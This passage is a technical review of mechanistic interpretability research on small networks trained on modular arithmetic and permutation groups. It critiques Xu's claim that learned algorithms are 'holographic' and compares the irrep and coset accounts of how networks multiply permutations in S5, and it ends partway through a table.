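All of these studies looked for waves in what a network had learned. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, looked for them in the training updates. This question is separate from Xu's February 2026 claim that the trained weights have full rank. Xu trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, using half the table for each operation and three random seeds. Xu used an SVD of 20 consecutive updates to the attention weights to find the directions in which the weights moved most.

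To find out what a direction $v_k$ does, Xu nudged a grokked network's weights along it by 0.5 per cent of their overall size. The response to each input pair is

$$f_k(a,b)=\|\Delta h_k(a,b)\|^2,$$

where $\Delta h_k$ is the change in a vector of length 128 inside the network.

Three standard tools found no structure in these directions. Head attribution, which checks whether a direction belongs mainly to one attention head, gave a largest share of about 0.14, compared with an equal share of 0.125 for each of the eight heads. (Xu's formula also separates the four matrices of each head, which would lower the equal share to 0.031, so 0.125 is the right baseline only for whole heads.) The changes $\Delta h_k$ were also spread over many directions. Their entropy-based effective rank, computed from squared singular values, was about 40 out of 128.

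Xu also used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal vector as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. For pairs of leading directions, the sets of 20 entries that responded most to each direction overlapped by 0.25 to 0.60, no more than the sets for random directions did.

Structure appeared when Xu asked which inputs respond most. For each answer $q$, average $f_k$ over all pairs with that answer, and take the Fourier transform $\hat f_k$ of the averages. The Fourier concentration is the share of the power at the strongest frequency:

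$$F_k=\max_\omega\frac{|\hat f_k(\omega)|^2}{\sum_{\omega'}|\hat f_k(\omega')|^2}.$$

For addition, the three leading directions scored 0.33, 0.16 and 0.40, at frequencies 26, 26 and 25. For multiplication in counting order, none scored above 0.11 and the peaks were at scattered frequencies. In logarithmic order, all three directions peaked at frequency 29, and the first one's score rose from 0.054 to 0.32. Apart from the treatment of zero, the two multiplication analyses use the same averages in a different order. Analysing the addition network in logarithmic order cut its scores to between 0.2 and 0.3 of their previous values.

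### How much the peaks explain

Xu compares the scores with 0.021, the average share of one frequency, but $F$ selects the largest of 48 shares, which averages about 0.09 for random noise. Compared with 0.09, multiplication in counting order looks like noise, and the 5.9-fold rise in its first direction's score is partly due to an unusually low starting score. The average improvement over the three directions was 2.7-fold. Scores of 0.32 and 0.40 are still far above noise, and the agreement on frequency 29 would be unlikely by chance.

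Even so, most of the power lies outside the peak, 60 per cent for the best-scoring addition direction and 68 per cent for the first multiplication direction. For addition, the second direction scored 0.16, less than the 0.18 of the fourth, which Xu counts as background. A peak at 29 also does not establish that the network computes with that frequency. Because $f_k$ is a squared length, two waves in $\Delta h_k$ can produce a peak at the sum or difference of their frequencies.

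Xu reports a negative result for subtraction. The three leading directions peaked at frequencies 16, 6 and 32, but their concentration was about 0.16, the same as the background. The ordinary Fourier basis should suit subtraction, which uses the same group as addition because $a-b$ is $a+(-b)$. Furuta and colleagues also found a few strong frequencies in the embeddings of subtraction networks, so the trained weights have a regular structure that Xu's measurement may miss.

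Nearly equal singular values could be one reason. In every run that grokked, the gap between the second and third values of Xu's updates shrank by a factor of 15 to 110. Unless all the values shrank together, the second and third directions became harder to separate, and the SVD may have mixed them. For small nudges, the sum $f_1+f_2+f_3$ stays the same however the SVD mixes the three directions, so its Fourier transform would be a fairer test.

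### Which polynomials networks can learn

Discrete logarithms help because they turn a product into a sum of two functions, one for each input. Doshi and colleagues conjecture that networks can learn any polynomial modulo $p$ of the form $h(g_1(a)+g_2(b))$. For multiplication, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are logarithms, and $h$ turns a logarithm back into a number. They trained two-layer networks on half the table for several polynomials of this form, and then added a term that breaks it:

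| Polynomial modulo 97 | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Extra term | Accuracy with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4a+b^2)^3$ | 100% | $+ab$ | 2.27% |
| $(2a+3b)^4$ | 100% | $-a^2$ | 3.93% |
| $(5a^3+2b^4)^2$ | 100% | $-b$ | 72.32% |

The last result shows that the boundary isn't always sharp, although the same polynomial with its extra term reached only 2.64 per cent modulo 23. Doshi and colleagues have not proved the conjecture.

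Furuta and colleagues emphasise factorisation instead. Their networks readily learned powers of $a+b$ and $a-b$, as well as sums of powers such as $a^2+b^2$, but struggled with $a^2+ab+b^2$, which they call non-factorisable, and needed 80 per cent of the table to learn it. Yet modulo 97 it factors into $(a-35b)(a-61b)$, just as $a^2+b^2$ factors into $(a+22b)(a-22b)$. The two differ in that $a^2+b^2$ is a sum of separate functions of $a$ and $b$, while $a^2+ab+b^2$ can't take the form that Doshi and colleagues describe.

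### Does $x^2+y^2$ await another basis?

Xu's networks also learned $x^2+y^2$, but none of the five bases that Xu tried produced a clear peak:

1. the answer in counting order
2. the logarithm of the answer
3. $\log(x+22y)+\log(x-22y)$
4. the difference of the same two logarithms
5. two-dimensional transforms over the inputs and over their squares

The highest concentrations were between 0.10 and 0.15, about the same as for background directions. The second and third bases are the same, because $(x+22y)(x-22y)$ equals $x^2+y^2$ modulo 97, so Xu tested four distinct bases.

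Since $x^2+y^2=(x+y)^2-2xy$, the network might combine addition with multiplication. Xu tried to predict $\Delta h_k$ from ordinary waves in $x+y$ and logarithmic waves in $xy$. Together they explained at most 4 per cent of the variance. Adding products of the two sets of waves raised this to 16 per cent.

Xu interprets the fourfold increase as a sign of composition. But cross-terms also added about 0.1 to $R^2$ for addition and multiplication, where the network has nothing to compose, so the gain may come from giving the regression more features. A network that learned all three tasks with shared layers provides somewhat better evidence. There, the share of power at frequency 26, the main frequency for addition, rose from 0.09 to 0.20 for $x^2+y^2$.

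The trained weights are probably more orderly than these results suggest. A network can place $x$ at the angle $wx^2$ on a circle, with $w = 2\pi k/p$ as before, and then add as usual. This would explain why, in the networks Furuta and colleagues trained on $a^2+b^2$, the output side used a few ordinary frequencies, as in addition, while the embedding had a strong cosine bias, as in multiplication. Because $x$ and $-x$ have the same square, a wave in $x^2$ contains only cosines in counting order. Completing the square shows that it also has equal power at every nonzero ordinary frequency, so the embedding would look dense even if it used only a few circles. By the same argument, the cosine bias for $a^n+b^n$ should be stronger when $n$ is even, as Furuta and colleagues observed.

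If this account is right, the missing basis consists of waves in $x^2$. Projecting the trained embedding onto $\cos(wx^2)$ and $\sin(wx^2)$ for each frequency would test this, although these waves aren't quite perpendicular to one another, so each true frequency would also show up weakly at others. The account still wouldn't explain Xu's result for the training updates, because a response that follows waves in the squares should have shown up in the first and last of Xu's bases. As Xu points out, researchers don't know the relevant group for language models in advance, so they would have to discover a basis rather than choose one.

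## The claim that learned algorithms are holographic

When an analysis finds no structure in a network's weights, the researcher may have used the wrong basis, or the weights may have no compact structure. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2026) argued for the second explanation after studying transformers that had learned three operations at once. Xu's "holographic encoding principle" holds that a trained network spreads its algorithm over all its weight matrices and uses the full rank of each. On this view, the algorithm looks simple only in the path the weights took during training, and no decomposition of the finished weights can reveal it.

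If the principle holds generally, interpretability researchers who study one matrix at a time will miss the algorithm, and low-rank compression will destroy it. Xu adds that removing a capability from a network might then require changing all of its weights rather than just a few matrices.

### Three operations in one trunk

Xu trained transformers to compute $x+y$, $xy$ and $x^2+y^2$ modulo 97. The three operations shared a trunk of attention and feed-forward layers, and each had its own head, a matrix that turns the trunk's output into scores for the 97 answers. Xu trained one network for each combination of three sizes, from 315,427 to 2.2 million weights, and five strengths of weight decay. All 15 networks grokked, with an average accuracy above 97 per cent on unseen pairs.

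For each trunk matrix, Xu computed the change over training, $\Delta W=W_{\text{final}}-W_{\text{init}}$, and tried to describe these changes with fewer numbers in three ways:

1. Per-matrix SVD keeps only the strongest terms of each $\Delta W$.
2. Joint SVD writes each $\Delta W$ as one long row, stacks the rows of all 12 or 24 trunk matrices, and keeps the strongest terms of the resulting table.
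3. Trajectory PCA writes the whole network as one long vector at many points in training, subtracts the starting vector, and finds the main directions of the path. It then keeps only the part of the final change that lies along the first few directions.

With the first method, Xu found flat spectra. Keeping 90 per cent of a matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular values) required 44 to 52 per cent of the singular values on average, and keeping 99 per cent required 77 to 80 per cent. Xu then rebuilt each trunk from the truncated changes, with the embeddings and heads at their final values. Random guessing would give about 1 per cent accuracy.

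| Network | Weight decay | Per-matrix SVD, rank 64 | Joint SVD, half rank | Five trajectory directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 67% | 1% | 97% |
| Small | 1.0 | 4% | 1% | 97% |
| Medium | 0.1 | 87% | 2% | 95% |
| Medium | 1.0 | 3% | 1% | 99% |
| Large | 0.1 | 74% | 3% | 97% |
| Large | 1.0 | 8% | 11% | 99% |

Across all 15 conditions, two to six trajectory directions were enough for every task to keep 95 per cent of its original accuracy.

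### A plateau is too short

Symmetry alone can't produce such flat spectra. Suppose each operation used five frequencies, all equally strong and with no directions in common. The cosines and sines would give the matrix 30 equal singular values, and its other 98 would be zero. Then 27 values, or 21 per cent of the full rank of 128, would hold 90 per cent of the energy.

A longer plateau doesn't fit either. If $r$ singular values are equal, it takes $0.9r$ of them to reach 90 per cent of the energy and $0.99r$ to reach 99 per cent, so the two counts are always close together. Xu's counts are far apart, at about 51 and 80 per cent of the full rank in the smaller networks. Even a matrix that used all 48 frequencies modulo 97 equally would have counts of 68 and 75 per cent. Several plateaus of different heights could match both of Xu's counts, but they would have to cover about four-fifths of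 the rank, and the grokked transformers described earlier used only a handful of frequencies.

### The random start inside the difference

A more likely source of the flat spectrum is the subtraction of $W_{\text{init}}$. The training method, AdamW, applies weight decay by multiplying every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. After $t$ steps, the initial weights have shrunk by a factor of

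$$(1-\eta\lambda)^t\approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}.$$

Xu used a learning rate of 0.001 and gives approximate step counts for three conditions:

| Network | Weight decay | Steps | Fraction of the initial weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 157,000 | $e^{-15.7}\approx 1.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Small | 1.0 | 25,000 | $e^{-25}\approx 1.4\times10^{-11}$ |
| Large | 1.0 | 6,400 | $e^{-6.4}\approx 0.0017$ |

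For the weight decays in between, the factors are between $e^{-12}$ and $e^{-19}$, based on step counts from a companion study of the same three tasks, Xu's *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026). Almost nothing of the random start therefore remains in the final weights, except through its influence on later updates. Subtracting $W_{\text{init}}$ puts a nearly complete copy of the random start, with the sign reversed, into $\Delta W$.

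Suppose, for example, that a 4×4 matrix starts as the identity, and training leaves only a 2 in the top left corner. The final matrix has rank 1, but the change has 1, −1, −1, −1 on its diagonal, so all four of its singular values are 1. Adding only the first two terms of the change to the initial matrix gives the diagonal 2, 0, 1, 1, which includes the trained entry but also two of the initial ones that training had removed.

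Real networks start from random matrices, whose spectra are predictable. Scale the entries of a large square random matrix so that its largest singular value is about 2. The values above $2\cos\varphi$ then make up the first of these fractions of all the singular values and hold the second fraction of the energy:

$$\frac{2\varphi-\sin2\varphi}{\pi},\qquad \frac{4\varphi-\sin4\varphi}{2\pi}.$$

The second fraction reaches 0.9 at $\varphi=1.164$, where the first is 0.51. So 51 per cent of the singular values hold 90 per cent of the energy, and by the same calculation 77 per cent hold 99 per cent.

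| | Values needed for 90% of the energy | For 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Xu's trunk matrices, on average | 44–52% | 77–80% |
| Random square matrix | 51% | 77% |
| Random matrix with twice as many rows as columns | 66% | 93% |
| Average of four square and two 2:1 random matrices | 56% | 82% |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison. The two-layer network has twelve trunk matrices, or six per layer, which fits four square attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices that are twice as long as they are wide. Xu's averages are slightly below this baseline, as expected if the trained weights add some energy in a few directions. In the large network, the count for 90 per cent also rises from 44 per cent at the weakest decay to 50 per cent at the strongest. Stronger decay usually leaves smaller trained weights, so the random start would make up more of the difference.

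This explanation is an inference from the training settings and the published averages. It doesn't show that the final matrices have low rank, but $\Delta W$ would have a spectrum much like the one Xu reports whether or not they do.

### What truncation puts back

Adding a truncated $\Delta W$ to the initial weights gives the final weights minus whatever the SVD discarded. If $\Delta W$ is mostly the random initial weights with their sign reversed, the rebuilt matrix is roughly the trained one plus leftover noise. For a 128×128 matrix, this noise is about a third as large as the initial weights at rank 64, about a fifth at rank 80, and about a tenth at rank 100. Xu found that accuracy began to recover at around rank 80 to 100.

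The noise could also explain a result that Xu found puzzling. Networks with stronger weight decay lost much more accuracy at rank 64, although the entropy of the spectrum stayed at about 0.87 at every decay strength. Xu concluded that stronger decay forces a network to depend on the weakest singular directions. But if the random initialization sets the shape of the spectrum, the shape should hardly depend on weight decay. The same leftover noise would do more damage under strong decay because the trained weights are smaller.

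Two tests in the companion study have the same problem. In one, Xu multiplied the whole change by 0.95 or 1.05, and accuracy fell to between 0.7 and 1.5 per cent. Xu describes this as uniform scaling, but with a factor of 0.95 the weights become

$$\theta_{\text{init}}+0.95\,(\theta_{\text{final}}-\theta_{\text{init}})=0.95\,\theta_{\text{final}}+0.05\,\theta_{\text{init}},$$

so the test also mixes in 5 per cent of the random start. In the other test, Xu set the smaller half of the changes to zero. Ordinary pruning sets small weights to zero, whereas this version returned half the weights to their random starting values.

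The joint SVD would fail to shorten the description of almost any network. It can do so only if the changes in some matrices are close to weighted sums of the changes in others, and nothing in the architecture makes that likely. Large random matrices flattened into rows are nearly perpendicular, so half the terms can't capture much more than half of what the rows contain.

### Why the path looks simple

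Trajectory PCA treats all the network's weights as one long vector, and a single direction in that space can be full rank in every weight matrix. The 4×4 identity matrix, for instance, has rank 4 but can be written as one vector of sixteen numbers. Trajectory PCA therefore needs only one direction to remove the random initialization from the whole network, while a per-matrix SVD needs nearly every singular direction of every matrix.

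A network can be "globally low-rank" and "locally full-rank" without containing any algorithm. If a randomly initialized network undergoes only weight decay, its weights move in a straight line towards zero, so one direction describes the trajectory exactly. The change in each weight matrix is a multiple of its random initial value, so it has full rank.

Even in a random walk, a few principal components hold most of the variance. For a long walk in very many dimensions, measured from its starting point, the $k$th component holds a share of $2/(\pi^2(k-\tfrac12)^2)$. The first component therefore holds 81 per cent and the first three hold 93 per cent. In Xu's networks, the first held 90 to 97 per cent and the first three held over 96 per cent. These shares are higher than the random walk's, but less striking than they would seem without that comparison.

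The recovered accuracy is better evidence, since neither a random walk nor pure decay would produce a network that can add. Xu's companion study gives the accuracies for one network with a weight decay of 1.0:

| Directions kept | Variance | Addition | Multiplication | $x^2+y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 20% | 37% | 48% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 74% | 89% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

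Adding the second direction made the network worse, but adding the third, which had only 2 per cent of the variance, made it much better. As Xu argues, a direction's share of the variance is a poor measure of its importance. One would also expect this if most of the movement erased the random start.

Xu suggests storing a trained network as its initial weights plus three to five directions with their coefficients, but this would not compress the network. Each direction has one entry for every weight, so five of them would take about 1.6 million numbers for the small network, five times as many as it has weights. PCA also needs checkpoints up to the end of training to compute the directions, and by then the network has already found its solution.

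Weight decay can't fully explain the simple paths. When Xu trained the three-task network without it, the first direction accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in the attention weights' paths, compared with 50 to 55 per cent with it. Xu's *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) suggests that AdamW itself contributes. Under AdamW, one slowly turning direction accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the weights' total movement, but this pattern disappeared with simpler training methods that don't scale the step for each weight separately. The gradients of individual batches hardly pointed along that direction, so it seems to come from how AdamW accumulates updates.

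Xu's research summary still states the holographic result without revision, and *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory for it. The theory starts from the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a training step on one example affects the outputs for others. If this kernel has only a few large eigenvalues, training moves the outputs in only a few ways, but each movement changes every weight matrix. The paper then states, as a proposition, that the change to each weight matrix has full rank for a "generic" network.

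A network with a few clean circles isn't generic in this sense. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of terms, each the product of an error signal and an input to that matrix. If the inputs span only twelve directions, the gradient has rank at most twelve. The path in the proposition also uses only gradient directions, with no separate term for the decay of the initial weights.

### Separable tasks and compressible heads

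Some of Xu's own results fit poorly with an algorithm spread evenly over all the weights. For each task, Xu removed from the final weights the ten directions in weight space along which that task's gradients were strongest. Removing the directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points but changed accuracy on the other two tasks by less than 1 point.

The experiment removed directions from the weights, so it shows that some directions in the weights belong mainly to one task, although Xu describes this as separation in activation space, the space of the network's internal signals. The separate heads probably account for part of the effect. On a scale where 1 means that removing a task's directions harms only that task, the whole network scored above 0.96 and the interior of the trunk scored 0.65 to 0.88.

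The heads were also easy to compress. When Xu cut only the heads' changes to rank 64 and left the trunk intact, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent in every condition. A Fourier algorithm would produce low-rank changes in the heads, since each head only has to read a few waves.

The initial-weights explanation also has to account for this result, because the heads start out random too. Two differences between the heads and the trunk could reconcile the result with that explanation. A head has at most 97 singular values, so rank 64 keeps two-thirds of them and leaves less noise than in a 128×128 trunk matrix. Noise in a head also affects the scores only once, whereas noise in the trunk passes through every later layer. Whether these differences are enough depends on how large the trained heads are compared with their starting weights, which Xu doesn't report.

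### Decomposing the final weights

Xu did decompose final weights elsewhere, and the results look quite different. In the companion study, the largest singular values of the query matrix $W_Q$, which helps determine where attention goes, were nearly equal early in training. By the time the three-task networks generalised, one direction dominated. Xu's *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports the same change in networks trained on one operation.

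*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports singular values of $W_Q$ for a transformer trained on sequences of brackets. The three largest were 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34 at the start. Without weight decay, the spectrum stayed nearly flat during training. With weight decay, the largest singular value after training was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001. The squared singular values of this second trained matrix add up to about 1.5, while those of a random square matrix whose largest singular value is 1.39 add up to about half its number of rows. The difference between the trained and initial matrices would therefore be almost pure noise, even though the trained matrix has essentially one direction.

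*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracks the singular values of the weights themselves and finds that low-rank solutions appear in all weight matrices, not only the query matrices, when the network groks. This happened in both modular arithmetic and image classification, and neither grokking nor low rank occurred without enough weight decay. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) credits Yunis and colleagues with finding that generalisation and low rank appear together. Mehendale and Chopra's count of 8 to 13 directions per matrix in transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97 agrees with this finding.

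The clearest contrast with the holographic claim comes from recurrent networks, which read inputs one after another and carry a hidden state from step to step. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, trained one with a hidden state of length 256 on addition modulo 113, then truncated the SVD of each trained weight matrix until accuracy fell below 100 per cent. Full accuracy required only 12 singular directions in each of the embedding, the output matrix and the input-to-hidden matrix, and 32 in the hidden-to-hidden matrix. With only the remaining directions, the network did no better than chance.

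Each of the network's six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) accounts for two of the 12 directions. In further runs with 30 to 70 per cent of the addition table, the number of frequencies ranged from six to eight, and the rank of these three matrices was always twice that number.

In the output matrix, the 12 singular vectors formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. This allowed Rangamani to delete frequencies one at a time. The network kept at least 99.4 per cent accuracy without any single frequency, but accuracy fell as the deletions accumulated:

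| Frequencies deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.9% |

The network has six identifiable parts, one for each frequency, but deleting any one frequency has almost no effect because the other five are enough to identify the right answer. A researcher who deleted them one at a time might wrongly conclude that the network has no identifiable parts.

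The embedding was harder to separate into frequencies. Its first singular component combined frequency 47 (coefficients of about 0.65 and 0.4) with frequency 29 (about 0.5), so about 30 per cent of its power came from frequency 29. Rangamani found no clear match between single vectors and single frequencies in the embedding, and deleting one frequency's components also weakened others. Nearly equal singular values could explain this mixing, and the mixing doesn't affect the low rank.

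Rangamani's network learned only addition, and learning several operations at once may complicate the weights. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, found that networks use the same frequencies for addition and subtraction, but that the frequencies for addition and multiplication become entangled in the same embedding dimensions. A penalty that favours few frequencies within each group of dimensions separated the tasks. Some of Xu's difficulty could therefore come from real entanglement, although entangled circles can still occupy far fewer directions than the full rank.

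Two tests on Xu's networks would settle whether the full rank of $\Delta W$ comes from subtracting the initial weights, and both need only the weights from the start and end of training. The first is to take the inner product of $\Delta W$ with $-W_{\text{init}}$ and divide by the squared size of $W_{\text{init}}$, which measures how much of the initial weights $\Delta W$ contains. If the initial-weights explanation is right, the result should be close to 1. The second is to truncate $W_{\text{final}}$ itself, as Rangamani did. If the trunk still works with a few dozen directions per matrix, the full rank came from the subtraction. If accuracy instead collapses at rank 64, as it did for $\Delta W$, Xu's claim that the trunk needs nearly its full rank would hold for these networks. This could happen because, for instance, AdamW scales each weight separately, which can turn a low-rank gradient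 into a full-rank update.

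## Permutation groups: irreducible representations or cosets?

For addition and multiplication, researchers who know the group can work out most of the algorithm. Every irrep of a cyclic group occupies at most two real dimensions, a cosine and a sine, so researchers can work out which circles to look for from the frequencies a network uses. Groups in which the order of operations matters have larger irreps, which are compatible with more possible algorithms. Two teams trained the same kind of network on the same permutation group and both found its weights concentrated on a few irreps, but they disagreed about what the network computes with them.

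### The seven irreps of $S_5$

For two of the 120 permutations in $S_5$, $ab$ means doing $b$ first and then $a$. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign irrep assigns 1 to even permutations, which consist of an even number of swaps, and −1 to odd ones. Permuting the entries of a vector of length five doesn't change their sum, so the vectors whose entries sum to zero form a four-dimensional invariant subspace. The standard irrep is the action of $S_5$ on this subspace. Multiplying its matrices by the sign gives a second irrep of dimension 4, and the remaining three irreps have dimensions 5, 5 and 6.

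An irrep of dimension $d$ again occupies a block of $d^2$ directions, one for each entry of its matrices. Here there are 120 directions in total.

| Irrep | Dimension | Directions it occupies |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 |
| Standard | 4 | 16 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 16 |
| Two further irreps | 5 each | 25 each |
| Largest irrep | 6 | 36 |

The last column adds up to 120 when the two 25s are both counted.

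Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to multiply two permutations, $a$ and $b$, in $S_5$. Each network had separate embeddings for $a$ and $b$, one layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and an output score for each of the 120 possible answers. It trained on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs. In the network they examined most closely, each embedding had rank only 17, with 16 directions from the standard irrep and one from the sign irrep.

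The standard irrep accounted for 93.0 per cent of the embedding's variance and the sign irrep for 6.95 per cent. If the 93 per cent is spread evenly over the standard irrep's 16 directions, each holds 5.8 per cent, close to the sign's share. The participation ratio is then about 17, although the network uses only two irreps. A little noise could also make PCA mix the sign with the standard irrep.

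### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such networks multiply the matrices of an irrep $\rho$:

1. The embeddings turn $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The neurons multiply them to get $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$.
3. The output matrix gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1})$, where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$.

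The trace of a matrix in a $d$-dimensional irrep is at most $d$, and it equals $d$ only when the matrix is the identity. The correct answer therefore always gets the highest score, and no other answer ties with it if the irrep assigns a different matrix to every permutation. For a cyclic group, the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

As evidence, Chughtai and colleagues first found that the traces of the sign and standard irreps together explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output scores, and that removing the rest didn't affect the loss. The neurons also fell into separate groups, with 7 for the sign irrep, 119 for the standard irrep and 2 that never fired. Deleting the part of the neurons' activity that depends on $\rho(ab)$ for the standard irrep raised the loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55, while deleting the parts that depend on $\rho(a)$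 or $\rho(b)$ alone made no difference.

They understood the multiplication step itself only for the sign. Four ReLU neurons can multiply two signs $s$ and $t$, because

$$|s+t|-|s-t|=2st$$

when $s$ and $t$ are each 1 or −1, and each absolute value takes two ReLUs. For larger irreps, they expected the network to do something similar but didn't work out how.

They also recovered the standard matrices $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons, with a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$. This does not directly prove that the network multiplies matrices, because they first projected the activity onto the 16 directions that the entries of $\rho(ab)$ span, and then chose new axes within them. If the activity fills those 16 directions, some choice of axes always gives the matrix entries, whatever calculation produced the activity.

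### What a coset is

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. For example, three books on a shelf can be rearranged in six ways, counting doing nothing. Doing nothing and swapping the first two books both leave the book in place 3 where it is, and these two rearrangements form a subgroup. Another two rearrangements move the book from place 3 to place 1, and the last two move it to place 2. The three pairs are the left cosets of the subgroup. In general, a left coset $gH$ of a subgroup $H$ contains every operation that consists of doing an operation in $H$ and then $g$.

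A right coset $Hg$ reverses the order of multiplication. In the example, the right cosets sort the rearrangements by which book ends up in place 3. One of the three pairs is again the subgroup, but the other two differ from the left cosets.

For a few subgroups of $S_5$, left and right cosets coincide, and the cosets of two permutations determine the coset of their product. The even permutations form one such subgroup. For example, an odd permutation followed by an even one is always odd. Most subgroups don't have this property, so a network that uses them has to combine a right coset of one input with a left coset of the other.

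### Detecting cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 128 networks for $S_5$ and 100 for $S_6$, the permutations of six objects. They found that the inputs each neuron receives from $a$ and from $b$ before the ReLU took only a few distinct values and were nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

In one of their examples of such a neuron, the input from $a$ depends only on the place $k$ from which the permutation $a$ moves an object to place 1, and the input from $b$ depends only on the place $k$ to which $b$ moves the object in place 5.

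| Place $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input if $a$ moves $k$ to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Input if $b$ moves 5 to $k$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two inputs cancel exactly when both places are the same, which means $ab$ moves the object from place 5 to place 1. The permutations that do this form a coset, so if the neuron fires, the answer is outside the coset. If it doesn't fire, either the answer is inside the coset or the sum was negative. Of the 25 combinations, 5 give zero, 10 give a positive sum and 10 give a negative sum. A second neuron with all signs reversed fires when the sum is negative. With neurons for all 25 pairs of places, the network can determine where every object goes.

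To find each neuron's subgroup, Stander and colleagues added up the variances of its input within the cosets and divided the sum by the overall variance, which gives 0 if the input is constant on every coset. They tried all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ and all 1,455 of $S_6$. More than 99.2 per cent of the neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and the vast majority of those scored below $10^{-6}$. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks.

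They also altered the $S_5$ networks in ways for which the coset account makes clear predictions:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 22.4 |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | $3.7\times10^{-13}$ |

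Reversing one sign stops the inputs from cancelling, but reversing both doesn't. The absolute value removes the ambiguity about neurons that don't fire. Stander and colleagues found this last result strange for an algorithm that multiplies matrices.

### Two accounts, one set of scores

Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits cosets equally well. In the standard irrep, for example, the trace of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The score $\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1})$ is therefore the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ move to the same place, minus one. A network that counts the cosets shared by $ab$ and $c$ produces the same scores. The right answer scores 4, and the best wrong answers score 2 because two different permutations of five objects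 can agree on at most three.

Stander and colleagues based a more specific argument on the output weights. These weights had an average correlation of 81.4 per cent among neurons that detect the same coset. The correlation was −0.2 per cent among neurons that merely had related subgroups, such as the one that fixes place 1 and the one that fixes place 2, even though such neurons often use the same irrep. The matrix account does not explain this pattern.

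But the coset account was incomplete too. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) pointed out that many sets of weights fit the description, but only some of them work well. If the five values in the example were 4, 0.01, 0, −0.01 and −4, the inputs would still cancel only for the right coset, but the neuron would respond almost identically to places 2, 3 and 4. The account also doesn't specify the output weights, except that they should be lower inside the coset than outside.

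The coset account also doesn't explain why each neuron uses a single irrep. A function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can always include the trivial irrep, and for many subgroups it can mix several others. The experiments on altered networks don't settle the matter either, because Wu and colleagues made the same changes to a network that they knew the coset account couldn't describe, and the results went in the same direction.

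### Twenty-five neurons with the same five values

Wu and colleagues combined the two accounts by looking at how neurons work together. They found that each neuron's weights come from an irrep acting on a finite set of vectors that it only permutes among themselves. They call this a $\rho$-set. For the standard irrep, the smallest one consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. If $p$ and $q$ are two vectors in the set and $v$ is a fixed vector, a neuron has the weights

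$$p^\top\rho(a)v,\qquad -v^\top\rho(b)q,\qquad -p^\top\rho(c)q$$

for the first input, the second input and the output. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair $(p,q)$, and all of them share the same $v$.

For the standard irrep, these are the neurons that Stander and colleagues described. The vector $v$ is a list of five values that sum to zero, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If $p$ belongs to place 1 and $q$ to place 5, the input weights are those in the earlier table. The output weight is −0.8 for permutations that move 5 to 1 and 0.2 for all others.

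The sum over all 25 neurons is easier to follow if each candidate answer is written as $c=awb$, which means doing $b$, then some extra permutation $w$, then $a$. The right answer has no extra permutation. Substituting the weights gives the score

$$\text{constant}-\sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{w(k)}-v_k),$$

where $w(k)$ is the place to which $w$ moves $k$. The sum is never negative. It is zero only if no value increases, and since $w$ merely rearranges the five values, none can then decrease either. If all five values differ, only the right answer has a penalty of zero.

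This score isn't the trace, although both peak at the right answer. For the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the constant is 8:

| Extra permutation $w$ | Trace | Score of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 |
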